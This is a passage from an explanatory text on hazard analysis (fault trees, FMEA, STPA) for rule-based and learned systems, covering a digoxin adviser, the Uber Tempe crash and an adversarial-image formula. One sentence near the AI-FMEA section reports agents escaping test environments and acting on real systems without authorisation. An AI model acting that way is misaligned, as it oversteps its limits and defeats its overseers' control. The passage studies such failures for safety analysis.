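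Such errors are especially hard to find when testers rely on agreement between programs. Knight and Leveson cite engineers who proposed testing two programs against each other and accepting any answer that both gave, because checking answers by hand is expensive. Two advisers built from the same faulty guideline would agree on the toxic dose, and the dose would pass the test.

### When a barrier's knowledge is different enough

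Powell and colleagues tested a simulated planetary rover that had two planners, each with a different store of knowledge. One planner described the rover's position by coordinates, and the other by named locations such as "initial position". If a plan from one planner failed, or the planner took too long, the rover switched to the other. The researchers introduced 28 different errors, one at a time, into the first planner's knowledge and sent the rover on missions to take photographs, communicate with an orbiter and return to its starting point.

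Adding the second planner reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41% in the three simpler environments, and by 29% when a harder one was included, compared with a rover that had only the faulty planner. But the rover with two planners still did worse than one with a single correct planner, because it usually detected an error only after a plan had failed, when some goals might already be out of reach. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers put errors only into the first planner, so the two planners never shared an error.

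The rover could not detect errors by comparing the two plans, because very different plans can both be valid. The same is true of antibiotics, where two advisers may recommend different but equally good drugs. It is often more useful for a barrier to ask a different question from the adviser, such as whether a drug is dangerous for this patient. But a barrier can have entirely separate knowledge and still miss an error. The table compares five possible barriers against the missing amiodarone rule:

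| Barrier | Source of its knowledge | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| A second adviser by another team | The same guideline | Probably not, because the guideline omits the interaction |
| A pharmacist's review | The same guideline and the pharmacist's memory | Sometimes |
| A limit on the maximum dose | The manufacturer's instructions | No, because the standard dose is below the limit |
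| An interaction checker | A separate drug reference | Yes, if the reference includes amiodarone and the record lists all the patient's drugs |
| A blood test during treatment | The known toxic level of digoxin | Usually, but only after the patient has taken some of the drug |

Analysts need to trace a barrier's knowledge to its original sources, since two drug references from different publishers may both rely on the same older one. They also need to check that the barrier covers the error and receives the information needed to detect it. If they cannot establish this for a particular error, it is safer to assume in the fault tree that the barrier will miss it.

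A hospital can test a barrier directly by removing known rules from a copy of the adviser, one at a time, and mixing the resulting wrong recommendations with correct ones. For testing a pharmacist, this would be more informative than planting typing errors. If the pharmacist caught all of 29 randomly chosen errors, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that the pharmacist misses at most 1 in 10 such errors. The result would apply only to the kinds of error tested, and the hospital can remove a rule only if somebody already knows that the adviser needs it.

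## When the knowledge is learned instead of written

The digoxin adviser's wrong kidney threshold is a number in rule 1. A pharmacist can read it, compare it with a drug reference and ask a programmer to change it. Suppose the hospital replaces the rules with a model that learns doses from past prescriptions. The new model may also give the standard dose to a patient with a clearance of 40, but nobody can open a file and find the number 30. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) say in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* that developers used to write decision logic into source code, and now they design neural networks that derive it from data.

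The top of the fault tree stays the same, with a toxic dose as the harmful event and the pharmacist's check as a barrier. The difficult part is naming the knowledge error as a basic event at the bottom of the tree.

### Counterparts of the rule errors

Each kind of error in a rule base has a rough counterpart in a learned model. The examples are invented and concern a model that learned digoxin doses from one hospital's records.

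| Error in a rule base | Counterpart in a learned model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False conclusion | Spurious association | Patients with weak kidneys all stayed on ward 6, so the model gives the low dose to anyone on ward 6. |
| False conclusion | Wrong label | The records count a dose as safe if the patient had no symptoms within a day, although digoxin builds up over several days. |
| Condition too broad or too narrow | Boundary in the wrong place | Few patients had a clearance between 30 and 50, so the model changes the dose at 30. |
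| Missing rule or exception | Unrepresented case | No patient in the records took amiodarone. |
| Conflicting rules | Inconsistent labels | Two cardiologists prescribed different doses for similar patients. |
| Circular rules | Training on the model's own advice | Physicians followed the model, and developers retrained it on their prescriptions. |
| Outdated fact | Drift, or an outdated document | New research lowers the safe level of digoxin, but the model still reflects the old one. |
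| Wrong certainty weight | Miscalibration | The model reports 95% confidence in doses that are right 70% of the time. |
| Rule used outside its scope | Use outside the training data | A children's hospital installs the model. |

A spurious association can be harder to notice than a false rule. While kidney patients stay on ward 6, the model gives them the right dose and passes every test on that hospital's records. If the hospital moves them to ward 2, the model starts giving them the standard dose. A reviewer would probably have questioned a written rule that mentioned a ward number.

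Yu, Tan and colleagues distinguish two forms of drift. In data drift, the inputs differ from those the model was trained on, for example because the hospital starts to admit older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, as when a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug. A hospital can detect data drift by monitoring the inputs, but concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so someone has to check the model's answers.

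Many language-model systems also search a collection of documents and give the model what they find. These documents are the nearest thing to a written rule base, because people can read and correct them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of an assistant for maintenance technicians. Its fault tree might look like this:

- A technician follows a superseded procedure (AND)
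  - The superseded procedure is still in the collection
  - The search returns it for this question
  - The model presents it as current
  - The technician accepts it

Pan and colleagues point out that no single component appears to have failed. The old document is a standing defect, and the question that retrieves it is the triggering case. A librarian can repair the defect by deleting the document.

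### Where the comparison breaks down

When the error is in the model itself, the analyst can stop the tree either at the model's observable behaviour (e.g. "the model recommends the standard dose for patients on amiodarone") or at the training process (e.g. "the training records include no patients on amiodarone").

Testers can measure behaviour, as in the underwater-vehicle study, but an error rate doesn't show what to repair. The gap in the records suggests a repair but doesn't determine what the model will do. In the rule-based adviser, the missing rule always led to a toxic dose for a patient on amiodarone unless something else lowered the dose. A model with no such patients in its records might still recommend the low dose, perhaps because patients on amiodarone resemble others who needed it. It might also keep recommending the standard dose after developers add some examples of these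 patients.

Suppose testers invent 50 cases of patients on amiodarone and the model recommends a toxic dose in 45 of them. The analyst can then multiply the share of such patients, 0.004, by the error rate, 0.9, and enter 0.0036 in the fault tree. This is close to the original figure, which the analyst got by reading the rule base, but it took an experiment to obtain. The basic event should be the model's recommendation of a toxic dose, with the gap in the records noted as a suspected cause.

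The triggering cases are also harder to describe. The wrong threshold affected patients with a clearance from 30 to 49 and nobody else. A learned model can give different answers to two inputs that look identical to a physician. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, demonstrated this with a model that outlines the liver in CT scans. They used images from 131 patients with liver tumours, and the model scored 0.857 on test images, where 1 would mean perfect overlap with the correct outline. They then altered an image with this formula:

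x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ C(f(x), y))

Here, x is the image, f(x) is the model's outline, y is the correct outline and C measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ C gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the error. The formula shifts every pixel in that direction by the same tiny amount, ε. The altered scan looked almost the same, but the model's outline was clearly worse.

Ordinary noise in a scanner is unlikely to push every pixel in the worst direction, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur in a clinic. Mercolli and colleagues recommend these images as a worst-case test. The result also means testers who try clearances of 49 and 51 can't assume the model treats the values in between consistently.

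An analyst tracing an error in MYCIN could follow the record of which rules had fired. Language models can also print reasoning steps, but Pan and colleagues warn that these may not reflect the process that produced the answer. The steps can be invalid even when the answer is correct, and a fluent explanation can be a rationalisation. The analyst can use the steps as a clue but should test whether changing a supposed cause changes the answer.

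Repairs are less predictable too. A new rule about amiodarone affects only patients who take it, but retraining a model can change its answers for any patient. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, which may be everything if the model was retrained.

### Insufficient function without a fault

Car makers have a standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448, published in 2022, which addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because a function is not good enough for some situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a camera may work to its specification but be unable to make out a pedestrian at dusk.

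The standard calls circumstances that expose such a weakness "triggering conditions". They correspond to the triggering cases in the dose adviser's tree. The car's specification may have the same gap as the car, so engineers have to check how the car behaves in real road conditions.

Pan and colleagues cite the standard when they analyse reports from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the companies reported 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues caution that these counts miss dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over from the car. That happened in the best-documented accident involving such a vehicle.

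### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its findings, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), include a timeline of how the system classified the woman:

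| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | She is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | She is standing still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | She is standing still or travelling along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | She is standing still. |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | She is travelling along the next lane. |
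| 1.5 | Unknown object | She is standing still, partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is in the car's path. The system recognises an emergency but holds back its braking. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | She is still in the car's path. The system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown. |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It used an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as driving along a lane, to predict where the object would go. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted they would stay where they were. It also gave no explicit goal to people outside a crosswalk, although it could predict from their movement that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

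Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had made the system wait one second before braking hard. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within a set limit. Otherwise it would slow down gently and alert the operator. The operator got no warning when the delay began. She had been looking down, and a phone account in her name was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

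An analyst could draw the accident as the following tree. NTSB did not draw one, but the events come from its findings.

- The car hits a person at high speed (AND)
  - A person walks into the car's path outside a crosswalk (K)
  - The system predicts the person's path too late (AND)
    - It has no goal of crossing to use (OR)
      - The design includes no such goal for people outside a crosswalk (G)
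      - The classification keeps changing and is never "pedestrian" (M)
    - It has no earlier positions to use (AND)
      - The classification keeps changing and is never "pedestrian" (M)
      - The system discards earlier positions after each change (H)
  - The system delays and limits emergency braking (B)
  - The Volvo's own emergency braking is off (V)
  - The operator is not watching the road (O)

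As an equation, this is:

T = K · (G + M) · M · H · B · V · O

Because M alone satisfies the OR gate, (G + M) · M simplifies to M:

T = K · M · H · B · V · O

The missing goal, G, no longer appears, although it looks like the most obvious knowledge error in the case. The system would have used a crossing goal only for someone it classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

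This result depends on what caused the misclassification, and the NTSB gives two accounts. In one passage, it says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because the design did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it treats the missing goal as a separate limitation and attributes the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects. If the first account is right, G belongs under M as its cause and is essential after all. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things, so the simulation does not show which change was necessary.

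The delayed braking mattered. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman, judging by the speeds in the NTSB's timeline. The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from that speed in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

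The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber disabled it in autonomous mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

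Of the six events in this minimal cut set, H, B and V were permanent features of the design, so each had a probability of 1. That leaves:

Pr(T) = Pr(K) · Pr(M given K) · Pr(O given K and M)

Once someone stepped into the road, only a correct classification or the operator could prevent a serious collision. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. One trip is not enough to estimate a rate, but if it was typical, the operator would fail as a barrier about one time in three. Uber had removed a second operator from its cars several months earlier. It also rarely checked the videos of its operators, though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 who had broken its phone policy.

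The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The tree doesn't rank the causes this way, because removing any one of the six events would probably have prevented a high-speed collision. H, B and V, all of which Uber later changed, were the most promising targets for prevention because it could have changed them before the car left the garage.

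This tree is easier to draw after the crash than before it, but Uber already had the most important information. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such people. Accident records would have helped less. In 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had a test car hit a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been autonomous, independent and free of such collisions, the 3/n bound would show only that the probability of one was below about 6 in 100,000 per trip.

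Most of the causes in the tree are decisions that people wrote into the design, and an analyst could have found them by reading the design. Only M concerns how the system interpreted its sensor data, and the tree traces M only as far as observable behaviour. The timeline shows how the system classified the woman and when, but not which features of a person pushing a bicycle at night made the classification change.

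### A medical model checked by physicians

Mercolli and colleagues, at a hospital in Bern, combine an FMEA with a fault tree to analyse a learned model used in medicine. They borrow the procedure from radiation oncology, where complicated equipment can seriously injure patients. The clinic maps its workflow, scores the possible failures, draws a fault tree and then decides which checks to add. In their example, a model marks possible tumours in a cancer patient's scans, and physicians use the result to choose a treatment.

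They rank the failures by risk priority number, as many FMEA teams do. These are some of their scores:

| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A physician misinterprets the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| A physician misinterprets the data because the model's output is wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
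| The input is unsuitable for the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The network fails | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The model scores high because the clinic doesn't know how robust it is, so Mercolli and colleagues make the cautious assumption that its errors will be hard to detect. A hardware failure scores only 5 because it is rare and someone would notice it at once. They warn that these scores are illustrative and that real ones would also be subjective.

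In the fault tree, the part that concerns the model looks roughly like this:

- The patient gets the wrong treatment (OR)
  - Staff administer the treatment incorrectly
  - Physicians prescribe the wrong treatment (AND)
    - The model's output is wrong (OR)
      - The input is faulty or incomplete
      - The model is inadequate for the task or performs worse than expected
    - The physicians do not recognise the error

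The branch for the model ends at "inadequate" or "performs worse than expected", which describes the model's behaviour without explaining it. Mercolli and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a clinic can use the method whether or not anyone can interpret the model. They conclude from the AND gate that good checks by physicians could compensate for an unreliable model. In a second round of the FMEA, the clinic could therefore lower the model's score for lack of detectability. Lowering it from 10 to 2, for example, would reduce the risk priority number from 240 to 48.

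The lower score would be justified only if physicians caught the errors. On this scale, a 10 means more than 20% of errors go undetected. In the trial of the lung pathology model, pathologists missed 78% of the model's errors, so on that evidence the score should stay at 10. A clinic would need to measure how well its own physicians detect wrong output before changing the score.

Mercolli and colleagues recognise that one check may not be enough. They suggest that each clinic keep its own set of test cases, including corrupted and deliberately altered images, and run them regularly and after every software update. This would help because retraining can change any answer. However, their workflow is generic, and no clinic had used the analysis to manage a real model.

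### Methods for newer systems

Bloomfield and Rushby describe work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, they found previously unrecognised hazards that arose from how the technology fitted into its social setting. Like the case studies behind the PHASE guide, this work is evidence that STPA can be useful for learned systems, but it concerns systems with a fairly narrow purpose.

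Pan and colleagues proposed a version of FMEA for AI in September 2026, which they call AI-FMEA. It covers language-model agents, which can use software tools and act on other systems, as well as simpler models. Analysts assign each failure to one or more of four levels: a technical component, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people. The proposal lists twelve failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. Several of them are knowledge errors or can result from one:

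| Failure mode | Typical cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | New users, or a changed collection of documents | More errors on a fixed set of test cases | Targeted re-evaluation |
| Overconfidence | Poor estimates of uncertainty | Errors that the model reports with high confidence | Referring uncertain cases to a person |
| Unsound reasoning | Invented premises or omitted constraints | Contradictions when the model repeats a task | Checks on the reasoning before the system acts |
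| Outdated memory | No process for removing old entries | Repeated use of outdated information | Expiry and deletion of entries |

A hospital could use the table as a checklist for a new adviser. The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detectability, so the hospital would have to decide for itself which failures to address first.

Pan and colleagues also use the four levels to classify real incidents. They assign the Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares mainly to the component level. Recent cybersecurity evaluations, in which agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems, involved all four levels: an agent found a route out, continued past the intended boundary, acted on systems without authorisation and exposed weak oversight of the test. This classification is useful for deciding who should fix what, but it was made after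 the incidents and does not show which combinations of causes were sufficient, as a fault tree would.

AI-FMEA is still a proposal. The three case studies that accompany it use statistical methods instead: the analysis of Californian disengagements, an experiment with deliberate attacks on an image classifier, and a simulation of a self-driving car's perception. In the simulation, errors in one part of the perception system triggered errors in others. Statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results less well, so multiplying separate error rates in a fault tree could be misleading.

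Probabilistic risk assessment is the family of methods that the nuclear industry uses to estimate the likelihood of accidents, often with fault trees. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, points out that the classical version assumes analysts can specify most failure modes in advance. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to general-purpose models, which may have no single task or list of users. They instead have assessors work through four broad categories: the model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the opportunities for action that it has or gives to others, and the areas of life it could affect.

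Assessors then trace possible routes to harm in both directions. Suppose a hospital gives its nurses access to a general-purpose language model. An assessor working backwards from "patients receive toxic doses" might reach an opportunity, "nurses can ask about doses at the bedside", then a gap in knowledge, "the model omits some drug interactions", and finally a capability, "the model writes convincing medical advice". Working forwards from that capability, the assessor might find another harm, such as patients using the model to argue against treatment they need.

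The method comes with a workbook where assessors record their assumptions and uncertainty. They assign each risk to a band instead of calculating an exact probability from past failures. This suits undiscovered knowledge errors, which have no recorded failures to count, but the bands still depend on what the assessors know.

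## How complete and repeatable the analyses are

Analysts can have the same gaps in their knowledge as a rule base. The digoxin adviser's tree, for example, has a branch for amiodarone only if someone on the team knows about the interaction. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that fault trees look objective but involve a good deal of judgement, because someone has to decide which branches to include and how much each one matters.

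A fault tree is complete if it includes every important cause of the top event. An analysis is repeatable if another competent team would draw a similar tree and calculate a similar probability. Repeatability is easier to test, because researchers can give several teams the same system, but teams that agree may all have missed the same cause.

### Judging a tree with missing branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when a large part of a tree is missing. Its tree for "a car fails to start" had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

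One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups each saw a version with three of the main branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they could see. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the whole tree put 19.5% of failures under the starting system, 14.4% under ignition, 5.1% under mischief and 7.8% under "all other problems". A group whose tree lacked the first three of these branches should therefore have put the sum, 46.8%, under "all other problems". It put 14.0% there. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

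| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, for example, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely.

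The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than the students, although Slovic and his colleagues concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the omissions. When the two groups judged the same pruned tree, mechanics assigned about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still gave the category less than half of what it should have had.

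The correct shares in the table come from other people's estimates, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but not who was right about cars. The participants also judged a tree that someone else had drawn, which is closer to reviewing a colleague's fault tree than to building one. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that a reviewer will notice a missing branch.

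*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for the effect. Causes may be harder to think of when they aren't on the page (availability), people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility), or it may be unclear which causes belong under which branch (ambiguity). A hospital that wants better reviews could warn reviewers that a tree is unfinished. This might help if they trust the tree too much, but they would still have to think of the missing causes themselves.

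The effect could be large in the digoxin adviser's tree, where the amiodarone branch contributed 0.0032 of a total risk of 0.0035. If a team left out this branch and, like the students, gave a branch for "all other problems" 14% of the total, the added branch would contribute only about 0.00005, less than a sixtieth of what the missing one does.

### Separate teams, same plant

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began a series of benchmark exercises in which separate teams analysed the same problem. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, explains that the aim was to find out how uncertain probabilistic risk assessments were. The four exercises covered the reliability of whole systems, common cause failures, human reliability and accident sequences.

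In the second exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails, at the Grohnde nuclear plant in Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), the teams had to identify dependent failures, model them and estimate their probabilities. They could differ at each stage. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a report on one contractor's part in the exercise, warns of two kinds of error that make results extremely pessimistic when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of backups.

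An invented example shows how two teams could disagree in this way. Both have to analyse a plant with four pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. Records from plants with two pumps show that 10% of pump failures disable both.

- Team A assumes that any shared cause disables all four pumps. The probability of losing them all is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Team B thinks that only a tenth of the causes that disable two pumps would disable four. Its answer is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

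Both teams could draw the same tree from the same records, and their answers would still differ by a factor of ten.

Human reliability is harder still to assess, because analysts have to estimate how often people will make mistakes. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on this subject. The exercise became known for how widely the teams' estimates for the same tasks differed. The digoxin tree also depends on such an estimate, the pharmacist's miss rate. Without measurements, two reasonable analysts could easily disagree about that rate enough to change the total risk fivefold.

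Analysts can give a range instead of a single number, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and his colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. In one study they describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. But the errors may well not have been independent, since the engineers were judging the same embankment and may have shared a mistaken assumption.

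The same problem affected the Reactor Safety Study, a major 1975 nuclear study that estimated the probability of a core melt. A committee that reviewed it in 1978 was certain that the study's error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. The committee's reasons included inadequate data and poor statistics.

Some safety researchers doubt the value of such numbers more generally. *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) finds insufficient evidence that quantitative risk assessment is fit for purpose. Defenders of the method blame bad assessments rather than the method itself. Rae and his co-authors answer that this distinction helps only if people can tell bad assessments from good ones, and they offer a model of the flaws critics have identified to help reviewers find them. A hospital could use this model to check how a team estimated the pharmacist's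 miss rate.

### Comparing fault trees, FMEA and STPA

A different method might help analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss, as Leveson and Thomas claim for STPA. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 bachelor's and master's students used fault-tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to identify software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

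The students found a wider range of requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no statistically significant difference in how easy the three methods were to understand, apply or use.

This is better evidence than a case study in which a method's developers apply it themselves, because the same students used all three methods. But the experiment was small and the students were beginners. Experienced analysts might be faster with STPA, or might find more with a fault tree because they know how similar systems have failed. A longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily make a system safer, since one requirement about braking could matter more than ten about door chimes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have also developed software to support STPA, so it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in any of the methods to repeat the experiment.

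STPA's wider range of requirements is expected, because STPA covers every command in a system, while a fault tree covers only one top event.

### Hazard analysis in AI teams

A method can't reveal a hazard if nobody uses it. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about hazard analysis for AI systems. Four worked in industry, three were consultants to industry and one taught software engineering for AI. The eight included the safety lead at a large autonomous-vehicle company and a co-founder of a startup.

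All eight thought considering risks was important, but only one described a formal process that a company used and tracked. Formal methods were used mostly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, companies often skipped the work because it seemed slow and nobody was sure how to do it well. Some organisations had a reason to avoid it, because a written record of a hazard may make it harder to deny responsibility later.

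Several of the findings help explain why an analysis might be incomplete:

- **Who takes part.** Engineers did most of the work. One team usually left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer may know best how people will misuse a product.
- **What they examine.** Smaller companies often considered the hazards of a model on its own and not those of the product around it. Some expected their data scientists to do all the engineering as well.
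- **What they are told.** A systems engineer said that colleagues withheld details because they thought the safety team wasn't technical enough.
- **How long they have.** One interviewee had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that the system had usually changed by the time a review was finished, so the team had to start again.
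- **What they use.** Teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which people had to update by hand and which made it hard to trace a hazard to the part of the system that caused it. One company knew of specialised software but wouldn't pay for it.

In one encouraging example, a company let employees report possible failures and paid them a bonus if a failure they had predicted occurred. This rewards people for thinking of unlikely problems, but an employee whose report prevents a failure would get nothing.

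Eight half-hour interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Martelaro and his colleagues recruited through personal contacts and referrals, and eight of the 37 people they approached took part. Two asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they were allowed to discuss the subject. People who agree to talk about hazards probably care more about them than most, so ordinary practice could be worse than these accounts suggest.

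### Building trees automatically

A computer can build a fault tree faster than a person, and it doesn't skip steps. *Computer-assisted Fault Tree Construction Using a Knowledge-based Approach* (Elliott, 1992) describes a rule-based expert system that draws fault trees. Elliott developed it at Northrop, an aircraft manufacturer. The user enters a block diagram that shows which parts supply which others, and selects the block whose failure is the top event. The program then works backwards through the connections.

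In one of Elliott's examples, the top event is the loss of power at a bus, a conductor that distributes electricity around an aircraft. Two main buses supply it directly, and a switch can connect it to two more:

1. The program starts at the AC bus. One of its rules is that a block stops working if it breaks, or if everything that supplies it stops working.
2. Main buses 1 and 2 have no suppliers in the diagram, so they can fail only by breaking.
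3. The switch has two suppliers, main buses 3 and 4. It stops working if it breaks or if both of them do.
4. The program combines these results into three minimal cut sets. Power is lost if the AC bus breaks, if main buses 1 and 2 and the switch all break, or if all four main buses break.

Other rules cover different arrangements, such as parts in series. Elliott compared the program's results with manual reports on an electrical power system and a hydraulic system. The program was faster and more accurate, and the engineer responsible for the manual report confirmed the errors it found. This confirmation makes the result more convincing, but Elliott was testing her own program on only two systems.

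The comparison covered only the step from diagram to tree. People had drawn the block diagrams, and Elliott took care to enter them accurately because an error in the diagram would produce an invalid tree. If all four main buses depended on one generator that the diagram left out, the tree would show that losing all four required four separate failures. The program is itself a knowledge-based system, so a wrong or missing rule could affect every tree it draws.

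Language models can draft a tree from a written description, with no block diagram. They can omit causes, as people do, and they can also invent them. A draft for the digoxin adviser might include an interaction with a drug that has no effect on digoxin. A hospital that wants to use such drafts can measure both kinds of error. Suppose its pharmacists list 20 causes of a toxic dose before they see a draft, and the model proposes 25:

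- 15 of the model's causes are also on the pharmacists' list, so the model omitted 5 of the 20, or 25%.
- The pharmacists look up the other 10 in independent references. Four turn out to be false, so the model invented 4 of its 25 causes, or 16%.
- The remaining six are genuine, so the pharmacists' own list was incomplete. Of at least 26 genuine causes, the pharmacists found 20 and the model found 21.

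The third result shows why the accuracy of an omission rate depends on the list used to calculate it. If the hospital had counted every cause missing from the pharmacists' list as an invention, it would have calculated an invention rate of 40% and discarded six real hazards.

Reviewers can catch inventions more easily than omissions, because they can look up what is on the page. A reviewer who starts from a neat draft with missing branches is in much the same position as the students with the pruned car tree. Reviewers should therefore list the causes they can think of before they read the draft. If the same language model runs the adviser and drafts the tree, a drug interaction it never learned could be missing from both the advice and the tree.

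### Finding what the tree left out

Using two independent teams is one of the best ways to find omissions, and their lists can also give a rough estimate of how many causes both teams missed. The calculation is the same one that ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a group of pharmacists lists 20 causes of a toxic dose and a group of cardiologists lists 15, with 12 causes on both lists. The cardiologists found 12 of the pharmacists' 20 causes, or 60%. If they also found about 60% of all the causes there are, the total is:

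15 ÷ 0.6 = 25

The two lists contain 23 different causes, so about two are probably still missing.

This estimate is valid only if the groups work independently and every cause is equally easy to find. In practice, some causes are harder for everyone to find, just as some inputs were harder for all the programs in the N-version programming experiments. The lists then overlap more than the estimate assumes, so the estimate is too low. If both groups copy the same 20 causes from the hospital's guideline, the calculation gives zero missing causes. The hospital would learn more by choosing people with different sources of knowledge. A dentist, for example, might be the only person to mention tetracycline's effect on children's teeth.

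Incident records can reveal causes that nobody on the team thought of. Slovic and his colleagues describe several that would have been hard to predict. The DC-10 airliner failed in several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. A team that knows about these accidents can check which parts of its own system run through the same place.

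Incident records are biased towards events that people notice. Slovic and his colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A hospital that collected incidents from the news would learn about sudden deaths and miss slower harm. Past events can also limit what people imagine. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen.

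Analysts can mark a part of the tree they know is unfinished with an undeveloped event, usually drawn as a diamond. In the digoxin tree, this could be "some other missing rule makes the dose too high", which shows that the list of missing rules may be incomplete. The event needs a probability if the team calculates a total. The car experiments suggest that people would guess this probability much too low, so it is better to use the upper limit from testing. After 3,000 cases without an error, judged by a standard independent of the guideline, that limit was 0.001. If the pharmacist would miss 80% of these errors, as with amiodarone, the undeveloped event could add as much as 0.0008 to a total of 0.0003, so errors nobody has found could matter more than all the errors in the tree.

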